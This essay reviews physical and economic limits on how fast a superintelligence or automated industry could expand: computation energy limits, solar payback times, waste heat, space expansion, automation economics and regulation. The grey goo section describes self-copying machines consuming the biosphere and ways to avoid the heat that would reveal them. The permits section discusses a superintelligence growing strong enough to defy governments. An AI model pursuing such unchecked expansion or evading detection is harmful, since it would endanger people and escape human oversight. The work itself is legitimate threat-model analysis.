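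## What limits does physics set?

Some limits apply however clever the designer is. Computers can't erase information without giving off heat, signals can't travel faster than light, and a solar panel can't help build another until it has produced some energy. We can't predict from physics how fast a superintelligence would expand, but we can rule out some speeds and estimate how many doublings are possible.

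### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum heat = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, the figure that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses. Ordinary chips erase information constantly. For example, a circuit that adds 2 and 3 keeps only the 5, which could also have come from 1 and 4.

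Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a logic gate uses roughly 1,000 to a million times that minimum each time it switches, and a single multiplication takes many switches. At full speed, an H100 uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule for each 16-bit operation, which is 250 million times the minimum for one bit.

Chips of the present kind could close only part of that gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the best they could do by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

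energy per operation = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the energy each switch uses. The other term is the energy needed to charge a wire of length L to a voltage V, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre. To switch reliably, a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, or heat would flip it by accident. C hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips could run on less than about 0.1 volts.

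Drawing values at random from the plausible ranges gives a central estimate for the ceiling of about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, though the ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. A superintelligence might reach the ceiling much sooner, but it would then need a different kind of chip to improve further.

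The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If Carlsmith is right that it does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it is about 35 times as energy-efficient as an H100, well within the 200-fold range.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, also consider chips of any kind that erase information. They assume that an 8-bit operation has to erase about ten bits, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. This estimate is generous because it makes no allowance for wires or errors. A safety margin of 10 to 100 times per bit would alone reduce the possible improvement to between 30,000-fold and 300,000-fold. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle beat Landauer's limit, but they would need very different circuits.

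### Heat, distance and electricity

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), reading a 64-bit number from a separate memory chip took several hundred times as much energy as one calculation in chips from about 2008. Engineers can shorten the wires by stacking memory and processors, but this makes the heat harder to remove. As *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) explains, heat from the layer farthest from the cooler has to pass through all the others. In a simple stack of ten identical layers, the nearest layer carries the heat of all ten, the next carries that of nine, and so on. The farthest layer therefore warms up 55 times as much as a single layer would on its own.

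Cooling still has room to improve. *DeepStack* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip gets rid of at least 1.34 watts per square millimetre, more than a thousand times the power of full sunlight on the same area. It also cites a design with tiny channels of liquid through the chip that could remove about 100 times as much. The heat then has to leave the building, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026) points out that pumps and chillers respond much more slowly than AI workloads change.

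The speed of light limits how large a computer can be if its parts have to work closely together. Light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100 chip. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times as fast as a human one. The distant parts of a very fast planet-wide system would therefore have to work together like people exchanging letters. Even larger computers would also have to support their own weight, and Sandberg considers this problem in a review of planet-sized computers.

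Power and heat are the first physical limits to take effect. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) says that they already cap the performance of AI systems, which are still far from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025. The table shows Davidson and colleagues' estimates, from early 2025, of the room for growth.

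| What could grow | Room left | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency of present kinds of chip | 200 times | 8 |
| Efficiency of any chip that erases information | 3 million times | 22 |
| AI's share of the world's electricity | 100 times | 7 |
| Energy supply, using solar power on Earth | 3,000 times | 12 |
| Energy supply, using all the Sun's output | A further billion times | 30 |

The second row includes the first. Some of the growth in the third row has already happened, because AI's share of electricity has risen since early 2025. The fourth row looks about ten times too high, since a 3,000-fold increase would require about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including what falls on oceans and clouds.

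They also guess that software could become about 10^13 times as efficient. Five of those thirteen factors of ten come from the gap between the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs in a lifetime of learning and the 10^29 they expected GPT-6 to need for training. Kaplan reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26, which suggests that much of this gap may have closed. The other eight depend on how much better than a brain an algorithm could be, which is very hard to know.

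### Energy payback time

More computers and factories need more power stations, which take energy to build. Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything else were free and all the energy went into more panels, they couldn't grow faster than

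growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time

For this panel, the limit is 10% a day, which means doubling about once a week.

An economy powered by today's solar farms would grow much more slowly. In June 2026 Binder reused the input-output tables from his earlier calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow. If that economy ran entirely on electricity from these farms, its power sector would take about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as went into it, directly and through its suppliers. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. The needs of other industries lower the limit to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months.

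With today's mix of fuels, the same economy could grow at 1.15 a year and double in about seven months, but this would severely damage the climate. If energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. Faster solar power would therefore make a large difference, but it couldn't make the whole economy double in weeks unless other industries sped up too.

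### A solar farm built to last one year

Most of a solar panel's weight helps it survive decades of weather. A fast-growing economy has little use for equipment that lasts so long, so Binder, with help from Claude, designed a solar power system that needs to work for only one year.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. Two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, turn sunlight into electricity. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts a quarter of that and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Each square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make, and the film generates that much energy in about 28 hours.

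Storing the electricity overnight and sending it 1,000 kilometres takes far more energy than making the film. The table shows how many megajoules the system needs for each watt it delivers. The film's figure is a little higher here because some electricity is lost on the way.

| Part of the system | Megajoules per watt | Days to repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
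| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The batteries charge by turning iron ore into iron, and discharge by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy used to charge them, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries. But conventional batteries take roughly ten times as much energy to make for the same capacity, and iron ore is almost free. If making every material took only the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

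This calculation leaves out the factories. A cell for smelting aluminium takes about 2.6 million megajoules to build, and in 16 days it produces metal that took the same amount of energy to make. Over a life of many years, the energy in the cell hardly matters. In an economy growing by 10% a day, however, the average cell is only ten days old, so building the cells takes more energy than running them. Binder adds up this effect over 36 industrial processes. If g is the growth rate per day, the payback time in days becomes

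payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

Growth reaches its limit when the growth rate g times the payback time equals 1, at about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. It is nine days without storage or long transmission lines, and 23 days with the lines but no storage, because lines that carry power only in the daytime need much more metal.

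Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite panels are not yet used on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, though the design needs it to last a year. Claude estimated each factory's size and build time. It estimated that most would take two or three weeks to build, far less than the 168 days Tesla needed in Shanghai. If every factory took six months, the same method would give a doubling time of a little over a month. With today's factory equipment, the doubling time would also be about a month, not counting construction delays.

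Doubling in weeks therefore seems physically possible for energy, even if 16 days is too optimistic. Binder is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Could tiny machines grow faster?

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's research note on the industrial explosion proposed a quick way to estimate how long any self-copying system takes to produce its own weight:

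replication time = energy needed per kilogram ÷ power available per kilogram

The reader estimates that modern industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. The table shows the formula's results for this equipment and two other systems.

| System | Energy (megajoules per kilogram) | Power (watts per kilogram) | Replication time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
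| Modern industry, low power | 100 | 1 | 3.2 years |
| Modern industry, high power | 100 | 10 | 4 months |
| Binder's solar film by itself | 41 | 400 | 28 hours |
| A molecular machine that copies itself in 17 minutes | 100 | 100,000 | 17 minutes |

The reader concluded that industry could copy itself in several months to a year, which fits the upper part of the power range. Drexler's replicator, in the last row, would need 100,000 watts per kilogram. To get that from average sunlight, even a perfectly efficient machine would have to spread itself into a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

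The reader estimates that bacteria need only about 1 megajoule per kilogram, because they feed on molecules that other organisms have already made. Machines could do the same only until they had used up the biosphere. After that they would have to purify metal from ore, a step that neither bacteria nor duckweed needs.

Storage and transmission would also slow molecular manufacturing, if it turns out to be feasible. A battery can't hold more energy than its chemical bonds allow, no matter how small the machines that built it, and a power line needs enough metal to carry its current. A nanotechnological economy that stored electricity overnight and sent it across a continent would therefore still take weeks to double. Tiny machines that used power where they collected it and stopped at night could do without storage and transmission, and Binder can't rule out that their energy supply would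 double in several days.

### How many doublings does the Earth have room for?

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Covering all land with Binder's film would produce about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times as much. That is only 8.4 doublings:

log2(6,000 ÷ 18) = 8.4

The expansion would take 134 days at one doubling every 16 days, or 8.4 years at one doubling a year. People would presumably want to keep farms, forests and cities, but leaving half the land uncovered would remove only the last doubling.

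Some materials would run short before then. The next table compares known reserves of metals and other elements with the amounts Binder estimates his system needs, in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 6,000 terawatts | Known reserves | Power at which reserves run out (terawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 18 | At most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 541 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 74 | 6 | 480 |
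| Nickel | 1,546 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Iron | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out within two doublings. But reserves include only what miners can profitably extract now, and the sea contains far more iodine. Other perovskites might not need caesium. Extracting all 1,500 million tonnes of known copper resources would provide enough copper for panels covering less than a third of the land, so Binder's own figures don't support his claim that copper would become scarce only after panels covered most of it. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, but this would require another redesign during very fast growth.

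### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* put this heat at about 0.02 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface in 1998. Energy use of 18 terawatts produces about 0.035 watts per square metre. This is roughly 1% of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, so, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) notes, it contributes almost nothing to global warming today.

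Exponential growth in energy use would soon release enough heat to warm the planet. Climate models imply that about 1.2 extra watts per square metre would eventually raise its temperature by 1 °C. If nuclear power stations supplied the energy, their heat would reach this level when total energy use was about 35 times what it is now, or after about five doublings. Beaming solar power down from space would cause the same problem.

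Solar panels on the ground avoid much of this heating, because most of the sunlight they use would have turned into heat anyway. But panels are darker than sand or grass. If they covered all land and absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight reaching it, they would add nearly 6 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth. To avoid making the planet much hotter, an expanding industry would have to leave more land uncovered or reflect sunlight elsewhere.

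Heat would also limit the self-copying machines of the grey goo scenario. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) imagined machines that used living things as raw material. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds and heat didn't matter, they could consume the biosphere in about two hours. But making each kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules of heat. There are about 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter, so the last round of copying would release 5 × 10^23 joules. To keep the warming to 4 °C, the machines would have to spread that heat over about 20 months.

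The machines could multiply faster if they heated the planet more. At an average temperature of 27 °C, they would reach the heat limit after consuming 0.001% of the biosphere. From then on they could release only a fixed amount of heat per second, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Freitas argues that this would give people time to notice the machines and destroy them.

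He also considers dust-sized machines that float in the air, take carbon from it and run on sunlight. A single machine could multiply until the dust blocked the Sun in about two days. Growth would then stop being exponential because the machines would be competing for the same light, a limit he calls the "opacity brake". The machines would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere. The same limit applies to any expansion that runs on sunlight, including Binder's solar film.

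These limits offer less protection than they seem to. McCluskey replied that machines could carry heat away from where they were working. They could also start by cutting living things into small pieces, which takes relatively little energy, and postpone the rest of the work. The cutting alone would kill people, while releasing far less of the heat that could reveal the machines. More efficient chemistry might also cut the heat a thousandfold, although Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

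### Expansion beyond the Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, 36 doublings more than solar power on all the Earth's land could supply. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might capture much of this power by taking Mercury apart and turning it into mirrors around the Sun. Epoch AI calls their work a striking example of exploratory engineering, the study of designs that known physics allows but nobody can build yet.

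"Eternity in Six Hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimates how long it would take to turn Mercury into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. It assumes that machines can do any task that people can. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy launches material into space. Half of the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up. Under these assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

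On these assumptions, a collector in orbit could supply enough energy to launch the material for another one in about three days. The pace is therefore determined by the five years of processing, which is a guess. The 31 years are also counted from when the first panels are already running, so they leave out the journey to Mercury. NASA's Messenger probe took more than six years to reach orbit around Mercury, although a wealthier civilisation could send faster ships.

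The next step is to launch self-copying probes at every reachable galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg give each probe a 30-gram replicator and enough fuel to slow down when it arrives. They assume half the energy collected for the launches goes into the probes' motion. The table shows how long the mirrors would have to collect sunlight to launch all the probes, and how much that time depends on the replicator's size.

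| Speed of probe (share of light speed) | Fuel for slowing down | Galaxies in reach | Sunlight needed, 30-gram replicator | Sunlight needed, 500-tonne replicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The 30-gram figure is based partly on acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from a more conventional probe that Freitas designed in 1980. Nobody knows how to build either probe, but even the slowest launch in the table takes very little time compared with the age of a galaxy.

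The paper is mainly about why we don't see aliens. Millions of galaxies contain stars old enough that, if expansion is this easy, a civilization from one of them could have reached us by now. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, or it usually dies out or chooses to stay at home. The engineering may also be much harder than the calculation suggests.

Light speed would eventually end exponential growth even if all these technologies worked. The volume an expansion can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so each doubling adds 26% to the time since departure. After a thousand years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Space is also expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. Probes launched today at 99% of light speed could reach only about 2% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

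## Which economic and practical limits could slow it?

Physics allows an industry hundreds of times larger than today's, and perhaps one that doubles in weeks. But rich economies take decades to double, and most economists expect that to continue even if AI becomes very capable. The reasons they give are work that machines can't do, firms that are slow to change, a shortage of buyers or investors, and the law.

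### Work that resists automation

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained how a growing share of workers ends up doing the work that is hardest to speed up, a process economists call cost disease. Suppose a country has 100 workers. Half make goods and half care for the sick, and people want one unit of care for every unit of goods. If factory workers become 100 times as productive, one worker can make enough goods for everybody and the other 99 can provide care. The output of both goods and care rises from 50 units to 99, which is slightly less than double. Further improvements in the factory add almost nothing.

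Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Cost disease is a bigger problem for living standards than for the expansion of a superintelligence. Binder accepts that babysitting and singing may become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but factories can build more factories without either service. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes physical growth from GDP growth, because slow-growing services make up a rising share of GDP. Coey (2025) adds that total growth could stagnate even while AI transformed large parts of the economy.

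The objection is stronger when the work that is hard to automate is part of making the machines. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, after the rubber seal that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

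That record fits the theory, but we can't use it to predict what full automation would do, because every one of those inventions left essential work for people to do. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth would speed up only once machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines did part of the economy's work in unlimited quantities. If that part now accounts for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

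new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that office work is about a third, or half of all pay to workers. Their preferred elasticity of substitution is 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Under these assumptions, unlimited office work would raise output by only 19% (they round this down to 18%).

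The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. In a simplified case in the paper's appendix, all workers are alike and move to whatever work remains, which changes the exponent to 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The last column of the table uses that version.

| Elasticity (σ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited office work | Machines do 95% of all work, nobody moves | Machines do 95% of all work, workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
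| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's main reply to the weak-link argument is that workers freed by automation could move to the tasks that still need people (top of the last column). If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then. This reply holds even if the tasks are poor substitutes, provided people do move. At an elasticity of 0.3, production grows 72-fold if they move and 3.6-fold if they don't.

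Workers whose jobs are automated may find it hard to move into the jobs that remain. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that is hard to automate include running a kindergarten, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Only the wiring matters much for building factories, but an American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in 4.3 years, so it might run short of electricians before the first displaced workers finished retraining.

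The reply also depends on the last task's share of total working time. If that share is a fifth instead of a twentieth, growth is limited to fivefold, or a little over two doublings. Extra workers can't help when what's missing is land or a legal permit, and they may not speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If an inspector must approve each stage of a factory before the next begins, 20 times as many inspectors could supervise 20 times as many factories, but each factory would take just as long to build.

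If people must do some essential task forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at it, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. But that limit may not matter for a long time. In their main simulation, based on American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend, and the path looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything. In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

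These dates are based on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when. Its answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more basic problem. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also leaves out AI workers, whose numbers could grow through investment while the human workforce barely changed. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them. The current model gives a reasonable forecast for AI that resembles earlier machines, but it is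 little help in forecasting a system that could do nearly every task soon after it arrived.

### How quickly would firms use it?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades. Their newsletter of the same name divides the process into four stages: developers improve a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Better AI mostly speeds up the first stage, and the later ones can take much longer. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious costs.

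Factory electrification is the classic precedent. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) cited the economic historian Paul David, who called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which often meant waiting until they needed a new building.

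Safety can add another delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra describes Narayanan's argument that a self-driving car has to meet failures on real roads before it can learn from them, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. Testing and public caution delayed Google's driverless taxi service by years, but they didn't keep its later growth slow. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020. The company, now called Waymo, went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to more than 250,000 in April 2025.

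The most cited low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. He estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, he combined evidence on which tasks AI could affect with estimates of the savings. He took about 20% of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within the decade, which comes to 4.6% of all work. With average cost savings of 14.4% on those tasks, the gain in productivity is

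0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by about 1% over ten years, including the effect of extra investment. His arithmetic is sound, but the cost savings he used came from experiments with the AI systems of the early 2020s. Binder objects that the estimate in effect freezes AI at its 2023 level for ten years. If AI could do half of all work and halve its cost, multiplying the two would give a gain of 25%. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with his figure of less than 0.1, without assuming a large leap in AI's ability.

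Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will stop improving, and they say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change how sceptical anyone is of their view. But they doubt that AI could far outperform trained people in many areas outside games like chess, and they predict that it won't at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. Their case is therefore weakest for self-improving AI, the kind of system that would expand fastest.

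Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what researchers count. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a typical day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (September 2026) still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life".

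Spending by businesses has grown much faster. The US Census Bureau found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation for this growth, since companies were paying for the work. Much of the growth came from programmers, which suggests that adoption will be very uneven, with software firms years ahead of hospitals.

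For a superintelligence, this unevenness matters more than the average, because robots could build new factories without every hospital and school reorganising first. Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion by a few years. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled employees than like railways, because a firm can give them tasks without reorganising first. That seems right for a new company designed around AI, but less convincing for the existing mines and power grids that the new factories would depend on at the start.

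For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI outperformed all software engineers, ran companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and controlled robots that could do every job in an automated factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 3.5% a year, instead of the 2.5% they otherwise expected. They cited slow adoption, the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed country.

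This result weakens Binder's claim that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen. The economists were told to assume something close to full automation and still expected slow growth. But their answers don't explain why factories that could run and copy themselves would expand so slowly. They were also far from certain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the survey, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

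### Who would buy the output, and who would pay for the factories?

Companies normally build factories because they expect customers. If robots take most jobs, wages will fall, and people who live on wages will buy less. There is also a limit to how many cars and other goods rich people can use.

Output could still grow a long way before demand ran out. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings, before counting things that only become affordable when production is cheap. But companies need customers who can pay. If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, most people could buy the output only if the owners shared that income or governments taxed and redistributed it.

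Governments can also buy what factories make. The United States built fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling its production roughly every 15 months, because the military bought nearly all of them. An arms race between automated economies could absorb any amount of output. So could a superintelligence that wanted more computers, since it would need materials and energy to build them but not consumers to buy them. Weak consumer demand therefore limits expansion only while people who want consumer goods decide what the factories make.

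Falling prices for robot work could discourage investment. Almost any investor would buy a robot that earned $30 an hour and repaid its cost in six weeks. But as robots spread, they compete with one another, and if the price of their work fell to $3 an hour, the payback time would rise to about 14 months. An investor might then prefer to wait a year for a better or cheaper robot. If everyone waited, the factories that would make robots cheap might never get built.

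Rapid investment would also cause shortages. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. Interest rates would probably rise steeply, because nobody would lend to a homebuyer at 5% if investing in robots returned 50%. Homeowners who had to renew their mortgages could be among the first to suffer from the boom, and they could vote to slow it.

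Data-centre spending in 2026 is the best current test of how fast private investors will move. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). They committed this money well before AI could replace most workers, so investors don't need to see full automation before they invest.

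The boom has already strained very rich companies. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that it pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. Spending can keep rising this fast for only a few more years, and only if AI earns enough to pay for it or lenders believe it soon will. A loss of confidence could interrupt the build-out for years, as happened to American telecommunications companies after 2000. The fibre-optic cables those companies had laid remained useful, and chips would too, although chips go out of date much sooner.

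### Permits, votes and rival states

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that a superintelligence would need factories, energy, raw materials, and lawyers to get permits, write contracts and lobby governments. It could ignore the law only once it was strong enough to defy governments, and it couldn't become that strong without building many of the things that need permission. A reader replied that self-copying nanotechnology could start from a tiny amount of mailed protein, with "no lawyers required". That would avoid the problem only if the technology is possible.

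Local opposition is already slowing some construction. By CNBC's count, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that the industry lost almost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

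The United States has more than 19,000 cities and towns with their own governments, so a company that loses one vote can usually look elsewhere. But the results show that opposition is not limited to one region or party stronghold, and data centres need places with spare electricity, which are much rarer than towns. An industry that doubled every year would need more new sites in its fifth year than in its first four combined. It would also need mines, smelters and power lines, which few people want nearby.

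Companies sometimes build before they have permission. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county approved permits for 15 of them in July 2025. Regulators can be much stricter after an accident. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in 2024. The suspension ended Cruise's expansion but didn't stop driverless taxis altogether, since Waymo kept operating in the city where the accident happened.

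Growth models often leave out rules that would prevent AI from doing certain jobs even if it were capable of them. *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of automation, includes several bottlenecks but not these rules. Such rules are already common. In many countries, only a licensed doctor may prescribe medicines and only a qualified pilot may fly an airliner.

Binder agrees that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but thinks it would be very hard to stop one. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another and take the profits with them. If the United States refused the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would have to cover every other country that might import or develop the machines. In an interview with Moorhouse, Binder makes the same argument about countries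 that choose to grow slowly.

Countries do sometimes give up profitable technologies for decades. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building dozens. Farmers in the European Union grow almost no genetically modified crops, though farmers in the Americas plant them on more than 100 million hectares. But neither decision cost more than a small part of national income. No modern government has resisted a temptation or a threat as large as an industrial explosion would create. If a country stayed out for five years while a rival's industry doubled annually, that industry would grow to 32 times its original size.

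An agreement might be easier to enforce than Binder suggests, at least early on. He says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but the most advanced chips still depend on ASML and a few chipmakers. Governments that controlled those suppliers could slow everyone else down. This advantage would shrink as other countries learned to make good enough chips with older machines. Rivalry could also slow growth, because trade wars and export controls cut factories off from specialised suppliers. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected such conflicts to offset part of the gains from AI.

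### Delays, slower growth and ceilings

These obstacles would affect an expansion in different ways. The table starts with an industry that doubles every year and shows how long it would take to grow 20-fold and about 1,000-fold.

| Obstacle | Years to grow 20-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3 | 10 |
| Growth starts five years late | 9.3 | 15 |
| The doubling time rises to two years | 8.6 | 20 |
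| Growth stops at 20-fold | 4.3 | Never |

Slow adoption, hesitant investors and the testing that new machines need before people trust them mostly delay the start of an expansion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organisational change to set the pace throughout. That would be true if every new factory needed people to reorganise their work, but much less true if AI systems designed, built and ran the factories themselves.

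Permits can delay the start of an expansion or slow its growth. If a government spends three years deciding whether to allow robot factories at all, the expansion starts three years late. If every new machine has to wait three years for its own permit, each round of growth takes longer. In the toy economy of steelworks and machine shops, that wait would raise the doubling time from nine months to 27. Growth would also slow if each new factory needed a human inspection, a license or an expensive loan, or if people consumed more of the output.

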